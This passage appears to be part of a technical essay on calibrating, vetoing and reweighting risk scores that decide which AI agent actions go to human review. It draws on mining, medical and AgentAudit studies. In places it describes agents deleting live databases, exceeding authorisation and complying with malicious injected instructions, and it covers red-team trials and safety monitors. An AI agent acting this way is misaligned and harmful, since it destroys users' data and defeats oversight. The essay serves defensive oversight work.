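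Some researchers have used the ratio in reverse, to estimate minor accidents from a serious one. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* found one explosion on record at a Chinese foundry since 2001 and inferred that 29 minor-injury accidents and 300 harmless ones had also occurred. It traces the ratio to 550,000 accidents, including 1,666 major and 48,334 minor injuries. These injuries total exactly 50,000 and have a ratio of almost exactly 1 to 29, so somebody may have calculated them from the ratio instead of counting them.

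Yorio and Moore (2018) point out in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* that nobody can verify Heinrich's ratio because his original data are no longer available. Other versions of the ratio differ widely. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes a later pyramid with only 30 near misses and 600 unsafe acts for each major injury. The versions may differ partly because they define near misses differently, but an operator would have the same trouble with its own definitions.

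Critics also dispute that small and large accidents have the same causes. In the Safety+Health article *Examining the foundation*, a former General Motors safety director said the hazards killing workers at the company had nothing to do with sprains and strains. He said Heinrich's triangle was "a huge barrier" to convincing senior management.

Yorio and Moore tested a weaker claim, that a site with more minor events is more likely to have a death the following year. They followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012 and found 668 cases where a mine had at least one death in a year. Each additional near miss was associated with 8% higher odds of a death the next year. Large mines have more accidents of every kind, though, and the increase fell to 2% after the researchers adjusted for hours worked and injuries.

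A follow-up by Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), *Lagging or leading?*, covered 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. It found that the odds of a death rose 3% per near miss after allowing for hours worked, so ten more near misses would mean about 34% higher odds. Near misses were the only type of event with a statistically significant link to deaths in the adjusted results of both studies, although the studies share several years of data. The law requires mines to report near misses such as roof falls and unplanned explosions, so these results support counting serious near misses but don't support counting every slip.

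The number of reports also depends on how willing people are to report. Mines reported 67% more near misses in the year after a death, which Yorio and colleagues attribute to workers reporting more. They also cite aviation research in which more reported incidents were associated with fewer deaths, and construction research in which pushing low injury counts towards zero was associated with more deaths. One explanation for the construction result is that pressure to show good numbers leads people to hide problems. An operator that rewards its teams for few near misses could therefore record fewer of them even as its agent becomes more dangerous.

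Near misses seem most useful when they involve the same hazard as the feared disaster. Yorio and colleagues cite an analysis of 23,000 serious incidents, which found that minor incidents were informative about severe ones only within the same hazard category. They also cite the US Chemical Safety Board's conclusion, after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, that injury rates do not effectively predict a plant's risk of catastrophe. Organisations can fail to learn even from relevant near misses. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports that airlines learned from near misses only in categories that people already knew had caused accidents.

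An operator worried about lost databases should therefore count the occasions on which only one safeguard prevented the loss of a database. Misdirected emails belong in a separate count. The risk is then the product of two rates that are easier to estimate:

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{action reaches the last safeguard}) \times P(\text{safeguard fails})$$

Suppose the agent tried to delete a live database in 20 of the 10,000 actions and a permission check stopped it each time. If the check fails once in 100 attempts, the disaster rate is 2 in 100,000 actions and the expected loss is 20 per action.

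### Tests and pooled records

The operator can measure the safeguard's failure rate in replays with injected faults. If it sends 300 forbidden deletions to a copy of the system, with faults such as timeouts and expired credentials, and the check stops all of them, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If the 20 near misses are taken at face value, the expected loss is then below 20, compared with a limit of 300 from the log alone. The calculation fails if the fault that causes the agent's error also disables the check, so the tests should include faults that affect both.

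*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into agents' tools with a probability of 0.2 and compares how often the agents succeed with and without them. Most of the 15 models tested kept nearly all of their accuracy. To estimate rare harms this way, an operator would have to record harm as well as success, since an agent can finish its task after deleting the wrong table. The operator would also have to correct for how often faults occur in real use. If 2% of faults end in disaster but faults affect only 1 action in 10,000, faults cause disaster in 2 of every million actions.

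Red-team trials, in which testers attack the agent on purpose, need the same correction. They measure how often an attack succeeds, but the operator still has to estimate how often anyone will attack. Testers also choose attacks that are likely to work, so the results are better for comparing kinds of action than for setting an absolute rate.

Pooling records across organisations adds real events. At least 98% of the mines in the follow-up had no deaths in 12 years, so no one could have learned anything about deaths from most mines' individual records, but together the mines had 413 fatal events. Fifty operators, each with 10,000 similar actions without a disaster, would reach the 500,000 needed to lower the bound to 6. If even one operator hid a disaster, the result would be invalid. The pool also has to count harmless actions, which public incident databases generally don't do. Operators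 whose agents have different permissions may not be comparable at all.

### How good ratings cancel a dangerous one

A weighted sum may give a dangerous action a safe score even when the estimate for disasters is good, because low ratings on other factors can offset a high one. This happened when SARS rated the folder-emptying skill benign.

Changing the weights can fix this only by sending most combinations of ratings to review. For a 3 on any one dimension to trigger review, every weight must be at least as large as the threshold. The four weights add up to 100, so the threshold can be no higher than 25. At least 241 of the 256 combinations would then go to review, including those with three ratings of 1 and one of 0. Keeping the original weights and the threshold of 50, and adding a veto for any rating of 3, would send 189 combinations to review.

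A cap limits the total score instead of deciding the case directly. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) uses one in its trust score for AI agents, where higher is better. The score is a weighted sum of ten components, each scored from 0 to 100. Security has a weight of 0.08, so an agent with 0 on security and 100 on everything else would get 92 without the cap. If security, execution integrity or faithfulness to what the tools returned scores 29.9 or less, AgentAudit caps the total at 30. On a scale where higher means riskier, the equivalent is a floor, such as a minimum score of 50 for any action rated 3 on irreversibility.

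A multiplicative gate builds the limit into the formula. One version for the invented rubric multiplies the safety that remains on each dimension:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \left[1 - \prod_d \left(1 - \frac{\text{rating}_d}{3}\right)^{\text{weight}_d/100}\right]$$

Four ratings of 1 give 33.3, as in the sum, but a 3 on any dimension makes the product 0 and the score 100. By contrast, Xu and colleagues' insurance score multiplies by irreversibility itself, so a low irreversibility rating cancels out high ratings for every other danger.

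Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the mean of consistency, predictability and robustness. They report safety separately and treat any deterioration in it as a hard constraint, because violations are "a *tail phenomenon*". An average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

The argument is sound, but it also applies to their separate safety score, which is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the agent in their example would get 0.99. If its other three scores were 0.8, including the safety score would raise its average. A reader who saw only the 0.99 might not be alarmed either, and the severity scale can't represent a disaster 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary harm. The hard constraint therefore needs to apply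 directly to severe violations. Testing for them takes many runs. One of the two benchmarks had 26 tasks, which each model attempted five times under normal conditions. A model with no severe violation in those 130 runs could still have a rate of 2.3%, or more if repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome.

### The case against vetoes

Most actions that a veto stops will be harmless, since disasters are rare. Xu and colleagues assume that each review costs $80. At that price, vetoing 500 actions costs $40,000 and will probably prevent no disaster. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a disaster would cost. If a disaster costs $1,000,000 and reviewers always recognise one, reviews save money on average when more than 8 in 100,000 vetoed actions would end in disaster. Operators can reduce false alarms by narrowing the veto, for example to permanent deletions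 of live data that has no tested backup.

Vetoes and caps can also turn a small change in one score into a large change in the total. In AgentAudit, an agent with 30 on security and 100 elsewhere gets 94.4, but if its security score drops by 0.1, its total falls to 30. The multiplicative gate has the same problem, despite its smooth formula. With no other concerns, a 2 on departure from authorisation scores 10.4 and a 3 scores 100. Nobody can rate an action precisely enough to justify such a jump. A sensible response is to add an intermediate step, so that a 2 triggers an automatic backup or a short delay and a 3 goes to a reviewer. The jump is also easier to accept when it matches an abrupt change in the consequences, such as whether a backup exists.

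Assessors who know that a 3 will hold up their work have a reason to give a 2. In construction, the same pressure may have led to low injury counts that hid problems. An operator can remove much of the temptation by triggering the veto on facts that software can check, such as the type of command and whether the database is live. If the veto has to rely on someone's judgement, that person should not be responsible for the agent's deadlines. A sudden shift from 3s to 2s after the veto starts, with no change in the agent's work, suggests that assessors are avoiding the veto.

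### Checking a veto against outcomes

Nag and colleagues' results allow a rough check of AgentAudit's cap. They ran five models on nine tasks and, for four of the models, classified how the agent behaved. They labelled ten runs "unsafe compliance", meaning the agent understood a malicious instruction and followed it. Seven of these runs scored between 58 and 91, well above the cap. Of the five runs that scored exactly 30, two had that label, and in the other three the agent avoided harm only through incompetence.

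The cap therefore seems to miss many of the runs it should catch, but the labels are also doubtful. Two of the seven high-scoring runs were on a trip-planning task that contained no attack. Each model tried each task only once, and Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models under test, judged every run. Nag and colleagues say the weights still need to be calibrated on data.

An operator can do better by replaying the actions its veto stopped, but it shouldn't expect to see a disaster. If 300 replays are all harmless, the disaster rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, far above the 8 in 100,000 at which a review becomes worthwhile. Lowering that upper limit to 8 in 100,000 would take 37,500 harmless replays, so a short run of them is no reason to drop the veto.

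The replays can test the veto's assumptions much sooner. Suppose that in 280 of the 300 cases an administrator could restore the deleted data within an hour. Those deletions were not irreversible, as the rating guide had classed them, and the operator can exempt data with a tested backup from the veto. In the other 20 cases, the loss was permanent and was small only because of luck or the data's low value, so the veto should stay.

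To find dangerous actions that the veto misses, the operator can plant known disasters in a sandbox and count how many trigger the veto. If 94 of 100 do, and assessors gave the other 6 a rating of 2, the operator should replay a random sample of real actions that were also rated 2. If any of these cause permanent losses, the veto's cut-off is too high or the assessors are rating too leniently.

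## Deciding whether to reweight

Once vetoes cover the possible disasters, the weights only need to rank the remaining actions. If harmful actions still get past review, the cause may be the weights, but it may also be inaccurate ratings, a badly placed threshold or a missing dimension, which new weights would not fix.

### The order of questions

| Question | What the records show if the answer is yes | Remedy |
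|---|---|---|
| Are the ratings inaccurate? | Assessors who don't know the outcomes rate the missed actions higher than the original rater did | Correct the rating guide or the rater |
| Is the threshold wrong? | Higher scores go with more harm, but many harmful actions score just below 50 | Move the threshold |
| Is the stated probability wrong? | The ranking is sound, but a given score means more or less harm than the operator thought | Rescale |
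| Is a dimension missing? | Actions with identical ratings cause harm at different rates, and a feature that nobody rates explains why | Add the dimension |
| Are the weights wrong? | Actions with the same total have different expected losses, depending on which dimension supplied the points | Reweight |

The ratings come first because every later check relies on them. Moving the threshold and rescaling both keep the order of actions and require the operator to estimate only one or two numbers. A missing dimension comes before the weights because its effect can distort the weights of the existing dimensions. Suppose most harm occurs when an agent follows instructions it found on a web page, and such actions also tend to exceed what the user allowed. A regression without a dimension for the source of the instructions would overweight departure from authorisation, even for actions that involved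 no web page.

Adding a dimension doesn't require refitting the other weights. *Improving prediction models with new markers* (Nieboer, Vergouwe and Ankerst, 2016) compared ways to add a predictor to an existing medical model. Re-estimating all the coefficients led to overfitting, in which the model fits chance patterns in the sample. Methods that re-estimated fewer coefficients, or shrank them afterwards, limited the problem.

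The invented rubric allows a simple check of its weights. A rating of 1 on reach and a rating of 3 on departure from authorisation each add 10 points. If two groups of actions differ only in which of these ratings they have, their expected losses should be equal. If losses from the unauthorised actions are five times as large, and the operator has ruled out the other faults, the ratio between the two weights is wrong.

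### The updating ladder in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar choice when a model developed on one group of patients predicts badly for another. The original model gives each patient a log odds of the outcome, $Z_0 = \alpha + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$, where the $x_i$ are predictors such as age. There are three standard ways to update it:

| Update | New log odds | Numbers to estimate with four predictors | Can it change the order? |
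|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the intercept | $a + Z_0$ | 1 | No |
| Adjust the intercept and slope | $a + b Z_0$ | 2 | No, if *b* is positive |
| Refit the coefficients | $a + \sum_i b_i x_i$ | 5 | Yes |

A new intercept corrects for an outcome that has become more or less common overall. A new slope strengthens or weakens all the predictors by the same factor. For a safety score, both changes rescale the score, and only refitting the individual weights is reweighting. According to the systematic review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, simple recalibration often works about as well as a fuller revision when a model ranks patients well but its predicted risks are wrong.

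Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, propose a way to choose among these updates. It measures how much better the refit explains the new outcomes than a simpler model does:

$$G = 2\,(\ell_{\text{refit}} - \ell_{\text{simpler}})$$

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood. If the simpler model is adequate, *G* roughly follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters in the refit. With four dimensions and a 5% significance level, the steps are:

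1. Compare the refit with the original model. If *G* is below 11.1 (5 degrees of freedom), keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refit with the intercept update. If *G* is below 9.5 (4 degrees of freedom), adjust only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare the refit with the intercept-and-slope update. If *G* is below 7.8 (3 degrees of freedom), adopt that update. If not, adopt the refit.

If *G* is 24 against the original model and 9 against the intercept update (invented figures), the operator should change the intercept and keep the weights. The comparison should use only the predictive part of each weight.

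Vergouwe and colleagues tried the procedure on three medical models. The c statistic in the table is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it.

| Outcome | New patients | With the outcome | Update chosen | c statistic before | c statistic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indolent (slow-growing) prostate cancer | 278 | 136 | Intercept | 0.75 | 0.75 |
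| Death within six months of a brain injury | 822 | 281 | Refit | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Serious infection in feverish children | 2,019 | 223 | Refit | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Indolent cancer was present in 20% of the patients used to build the prostate model and 49% of the new group. The refit model fit the new data far better than the original (*G* = 326), but not significantly better than the original with only its intercept updated (*G* = 7.3 on 7 degrees of freedom, p = 0.40). Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from adjusting for the change in the overall rate. Researchers who had compared the refit only with the original would have needlessly replaced all seven coefficients with overfitted ones. An operator could make the same mistake after a general rise in harm, because a refit would then fit better than the old score even if every weight was right.

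The other two examples show that a statistically significant refit may have little practical value, since it raised the c statistic by only 0.01.

In simulations where the original model was correct, the procedure made an unnecessary update 5% to 8% of the time. Its coefficients were much closer to the true ones than those from automatic refitting, but a cautious procedure was bound to do well when no update was needed. The procedure does not include adding predictors, and Vergouwe and colleagues still advise considering shrinkage after a refit. When the data contain few harmful actions, the procedure will usually keep the original weights whether or not they are right, so keeping them doesn't confirm that they are right.

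### How many harmful actions are enough

A common rule of thumb asks for 10 events per coefficient, which would mean 40 harmful actions for a rubric with four dimensions. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, consider this too simple, because the number also depends on how common the outcome is and how well the model predicts it. One of their criteria limits overfitting:

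$$n = \frac{P}{(S-1)\,\ln(1 - R^2/S)}$$

*P* is the number of coefficients. *S* is 0.9 if the operator accepts a model whose effects need to shrink by 10%. $R^2$ is the Cox–Snell measure of fit, which can't get far above 0 when the outcome is rare. In the earlier invented replay, 0.6% of actions were harmful, so the maximum was about 0.071. In one example, Riley and colleagues cautiously assume that a model explains 15% of the maximum. If the ratings do the same, $R^2$ is 0.0106, and four coefficients require about 3,400 actions, about 20 of them harmful. Adding the products of all six pairs of dimensions would raise the requirement to about 8,400 actions, about 51 of them harmful.

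These are minimums for the model as a whole, and a single weight can remain very uncertain. Suppose again that every 10 points of weight doubles the odds of harm, and that new data resemble the earlier replay. The operator then needs about 67 harmful actions to have an 80% chance of detecting that the weight for departure from authorisation is 10 points too low, and about 270 to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point error.

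Reliable scores for uncommon kinds of action require still more data. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) examined a model of acute kidney injury for which the standard criteria required 511 patients. Even with 795 patients, the 95% interval for an individual's risk was 17 percentage points wide on average, and 35 points wide for Asian patients. A safety score might similarly be well calibrated overall but unreliable for uncommon actions, such as the few payments in a log that is mostly file edits.

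All these figures assume independent cases, so harmful actions from the same incident count for less, as with the 700 agents. An operator with too few independent cases can still rescale because, as Riley and colleagues note in the 2020 paper, adjusting one or two numbers requires a smaller sample than refitting every coefficient.

### Testing new weights on held-out data

An operator with enough data to fit new weights should test them on other actions, because the weights will look too good on the data used to fit them. In an invented example, the operator replays 10,000 held-out actions, 60 of them harmful, and checks which ones the old and new weights would each flag for review.

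| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 24 | 36 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 476 | 564 |
| Total reviews | 500 | 600 |
| Net benefit at 2% | 0.0014 | 0.0024 |

The new weights catch 14 harmful actions that the old ones missed, and miss 2 that the old ones caught. The exact McNemar test uses only these 16 cases. If the two sets of weights were equally good, each case would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2, in either direction, is

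$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 16 + 120}{2^{16}} = 0.004$$

Net benefit also accounts for the extra reviews. It is the share of all actions that are harmful and flagged, minus a penalty for the harmless ones flagged:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of harmful and harmless actions flagged, *n* is the total number of actions, and $p_t$ is the action threshold, the probability of harm at which a review is just worth its cost. At 2%, the operator is willing to make 49 unnecessary reviews to catch one harmful action. If a review costs $80, that corresponds to a loss of $4,000 per harm. The new weights' net benefit is

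$$0.0036 - 0.0564 \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} = 0.0024$$

The gain of 0.0010 is equivalent to catching 10 more harmful actions per 10,000 with no additional false alarms. Its 95% interval is roughly 0.0002 to 0.0018. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the 16 harmful actions on which the weights disagree.

Net benefit counts every harm as equally bad. If the 14 newly caught actions would have cost $4,000 each, catching them saves $56,000, or $48,000 after paying $8,000 for the 100 extra reviews. The change would still lose money if the 2 newly missed actions cost more than $24,000 each, so the operator should read those two cases before adopting the new weights. The formula also assumes that reviewers stop every harmful action they see.

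Clustering can also overturn the result. If 10 of the 14 newly caught actions belong to one incident, the new weights do better on 5 incidents and worse on 2, and the p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.45.

The new weights also flag 100 more actions, which gives them an unfair advantage. The operator can remove this advantage by adjusting the thresholds so that both sets of weights produce the same number of reviews, breaking ties between equal scores at random.

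| Reviews | Harmful actions caught by old weights | Harmful actions caught by new weights |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24 | 32 |
| 600 | 27 | 36 |

The new weights still do better, but at 500 reviews they gain 11 harmful actions and lose 3, with a p-value of 0.057. This is the comparison that bears on the definition of an under-weighted dimension, and its evidence is weaker than that of the original comparison, where the p-value was 0.004. The test set is also small. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rule of thumb as at least 100 events and 100 non-events, and warns that even this can be too few, depending on the model and the setting.

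### Testing after every incident

With a p-value of 0.057, an operator may well want to test again after the next incident. If the old weights were fine, twelve independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time, and 52 weekly tests would do so 93% of the time. Tests that reuse old data overlap, so the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly, but anyone who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually get one. Testing in response to an incident makes the problem worse, because the latest data are then certain to contain a harm, and people tend to test the dimension the incident brought to mind.

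False alarms are also common in automated monitoring. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days in which the data did not change. One widely used detector raised an alarm on all 30 days when it received 50 cases a day, and on an average of 1.6 days when it received 200. Singh recommends a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter to allow for the number of tests, but the published false-alarm counts for three detectors are the same with and without it.

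*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested monitors for an AI safety classifier. One monitor, which tracked the share of low-confidence judgements, raised an alarm in all 90 runs that had no drift, because the share was 6.1% during calibration and 7.3% in the new traffic. The 90 runs were versions of a single stream, so the result is closer to one false alarm than to 90 independent ones.

Sequential tests allow an operator to look at the evidence as often as it likes. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, uses e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 if nothing is wrong. Multiplying them gives a running total of the evidence:

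$$M_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} e_s \qquad\qquad P\left(M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any time}\right) \le \alpha$$

The second expression, a result known as Ville's inequality, limits the chance of a false alarm to α however many times anyone checks.

To compare two sets of weights, the operator fixes both in advance, gives them the same number of reviews and waits for harmful incidents that only one set flags. It multiplies the total by 1.5 if the new weights flag the incident and by 0.5 if the old ones do. If the two sets are equally good, the average multiplier is 1. With α at 0.05, the operator has its evidence when the total reaches 20, which takes at least eight incidents. In the replay at 500 reviews, the total after 11 gains and 3 losses would be

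$$1.5^{11} \times 0.5^{3} = 10.8$$

The operator should keep collecting cases, unless the gains came early enough for the total to have passed 20 along the way.

Farran's own monitor checks for changes in how well a model's stated probabilities match outcomes, so it would not detect weights that had been equally wrong from the start. In its tests, it detected changes about as often as the strongest alternatives, but took much longer when a change affected only some kinds of input.

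A stricter alarm threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real problem. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of monitoring for clinical risk models, found a setting that produced no false alarms in one group of patients, but warned that a faulty model could keep scoring patients until the alarm was raised. It recommends choosing the acceptable rate of false alarms in advance.

### Fixed weights or routine updates

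An operator can keep the experts' weights until the evidence against them is strong, or update them routinely with shrinkage. Waiting keeps scores comparable over time and avoids reacting to chance. But the experts set the original weights without outcome evidence, so it is odd to require strong evidence only for their replacements. Preventable harm also continues while the operator waits.

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared several updating policies on US lung transplants. They used transplants from 2007 to 2009 to fit a model predicting death within a year, then followed 10,948 later patients, updating the model every quarter. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. The c statistic measures ranking, as before.

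| Policy | Brier score | c statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Adjust the intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 |
| Adjust the intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.575 |
| Refit every coefficient | 0.118 | 0.570 |

Quarterly refitting ranked patients worse than the old model did. Each quarter had only about 60 deaths to estimate 15 numbers from. Closed testing chose a refit in 5 of the 24 quarters, which probably explains why it also did badly. When the refits used eight quarters of data, their Brier score matched that of recalibration.

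These results support frequent rescaling, but they don't settle the choice between the two policies. The death rate fell from 17.8% to 13.2% between the two periods, which a new intercept can correct for. When an operator replaces the model behind its agent, the links between ratings and harm may change much more. Also, none of the policies used shrinkage. With the prior from the section on estimating weights, a dataset a tenth the size of the invented replay would raise the weight for departure from authorisation from 10 to about 16, compared with 27 for the full replay. Such an update is much less risky than a full refit on six harmful actions.

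A reasonable compromise is to calculate shrunken weights on a fixed schedule but adopt them only if they pass a test on held-out data, with the number of reviews kept equal. The operator can rescale the score more often. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) describes a chart that uses only predictions and outcomes to signal when the stated probabilities no longer match what happens. Frequent reweighting has another drawback, which is that agents and their users adapt to each new version of the score.

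### Whether lowering a weight should need more proof

Many people would accept requiring stronger evidence to lower a safety weight than to raise one. Missed harm is usually worse than an unnecessary review. A heavily weighted dimension can also look safe in the logs because reviewers stopped the dangerous actions.

The rule doesn't work when the weights must add up to 100, because raising one weight then lowers at least one other. The operator who raised the weight on departure from authorisation from 10 to 30 took the points from irreversibility and reach, and as a result action X, the permanent deletion, was no longer reviewed. Under the rule, that single change would need both the weaker and the stronger level of proof.

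Dropping the fixed total avoids the contradiction. If the weight for departure from authorisation rises to 30 while the other weights and the threshold of 50 stay the same, no action loses points. But the number of rating combinations that go to review rises from 136 to 176 out of 256. If reviewers can't handle the increase, the operator has to raise the threshold, and some actions that used to go to review no longer will.

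The case for demanding extra proof because missed harms are worse than unnecessary reviews is also weaker than it looks. A 2% action threshold already treats a missed harm as 49 times as bad as an unnecessary review, so demanding extra proof for the same reason counts that difference twice. The concern about biased logs still holds, since net benefit can't correct for outcomes that nobody saw.

Applying the stricter standard to actions makes more sense than applying it to weights. Before a change, the operator can list every kind of action that would no longer be reviewed and replay a sample of each. Review stops being worthwhile when the harm rate is below 2%. By the rule of three, 150 independent replays without harm put the rate below that limit with 95% confidence. Kinds of action that could cause unusually severe harm need a lower limit, and therefore more replays.

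### Reweighting for a structural reason

Sometimes an operator has a reason to change the weights before any outcomes arrive. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, launched RiskRubric in September 2025 to grade AI models on six aspects of trustworthiness. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) announced a revision that extends RiskRubric to AI agents and to MCP servers, which give models access to tools and data. The revision drops the vendor's reputation and adds "excessive agency", which covers whether a system stays within its permitted scope.

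| Aspect | Old weight | New weight | Old weight scaled to make room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15% | 16% | 13.3% |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% | 17.7% |
| Security | 25% | 20% | 22.1% |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% | 17.7% |
| Safety | 15% | 16% | 13.3% |
| Reputation | 5% | – | – |
| Excessive agency | – | 16% | 16% |

Catteddu's reasons for the exchange are structural. Reputation mixed up a vendor's track record with its model's behaviour, and agents can act beyond their limits in ways that a plain model can't. In the order of questions above, this was a missing dimension, and adding one can be justified without outcome data.

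The last column shows what the other weights would have been if the alliance had only made room for the new aspect and kept their proportions. The alliance also raised transparency and safety relative to security, reliability and privacy, and made every weight equal except security's. Catteddu gives no separate reason for these changes. He says that the updates make the scores more representative of real-world risk, which needs evidence from incidents, but he cites no outcomes. Near-equal weights are defensible without such evidence, but Catteddu doesn't make that argument in the announcement.

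A system that scored 80 on all six old aspects had a total of 80. If it scores 40 on excessive agency and its other scores stay the same, its new total is 73.6, although the system hasn't changed. The alliance requires evaluators to declare which version of the method they used and to keep the raw test results, so readers can tell whether a score changed because of a new formula or a new risk.

### The written record

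An operator needs the same discipline when it changes its own weights. It should start the record of each change before the evidence is in, by writing down the conditions that will trigger a revision. The entries in this example are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The running total of evidence reaches 20, or the agent gets a new type of tool |
| Parallel run | Both versions score the next 10,000 actions, and only the old one decides |
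| Approval | The head of security signs after reading the list of actions that would lose their reviews |
| Version | Weights 2.0, threshold 46, rating guide 1.3, rater model and date |
| Rollback | Return to version 1.0 after 8 harmful incidents that only the old weights would have flagged |

A single incident should prompt an investigation of the ratings, the threshold and any missing dimensions, but not a refit of the weights. An operator who chooses the condition for a refit after seeing the data can always find one that the data meet.

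The parallel run tests the new weights on current work rather than on old logs. The old weights stay in force during the run, so nobody loses protection. The operator replays the actions for which the old and new weights lead to different decisions, including any that reviewers stopped. The run has to be long enough to produce such cases. In the held-out example at 500 reviews, 10,000 actions included only 14 harmful ones for which the decisions differed.

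As with a veto, the person who approves the change should not be responsible for the agent's deadlines. The record should keep the predictive and value parts of each weight in separate columns. Every logged score should include the version number of the weights used, and the operator should keep the original ratings so that it can rescore old actions under new weights.

After the switch, the old weights should keep running in the background, because otherwise nobody will know which harmful actions they would have caught. The replay predicts that the new weights will miss about 3 of these per 10,000 actions. If that rate is right and the incidents are independent, the chance of 8 or more misses in 10,000 actions is only about 1%, so 8 is a reasonable threshold for a rollback. One severe miss should also trigger a rollback, because restoring the old weights won't bring back lost data.
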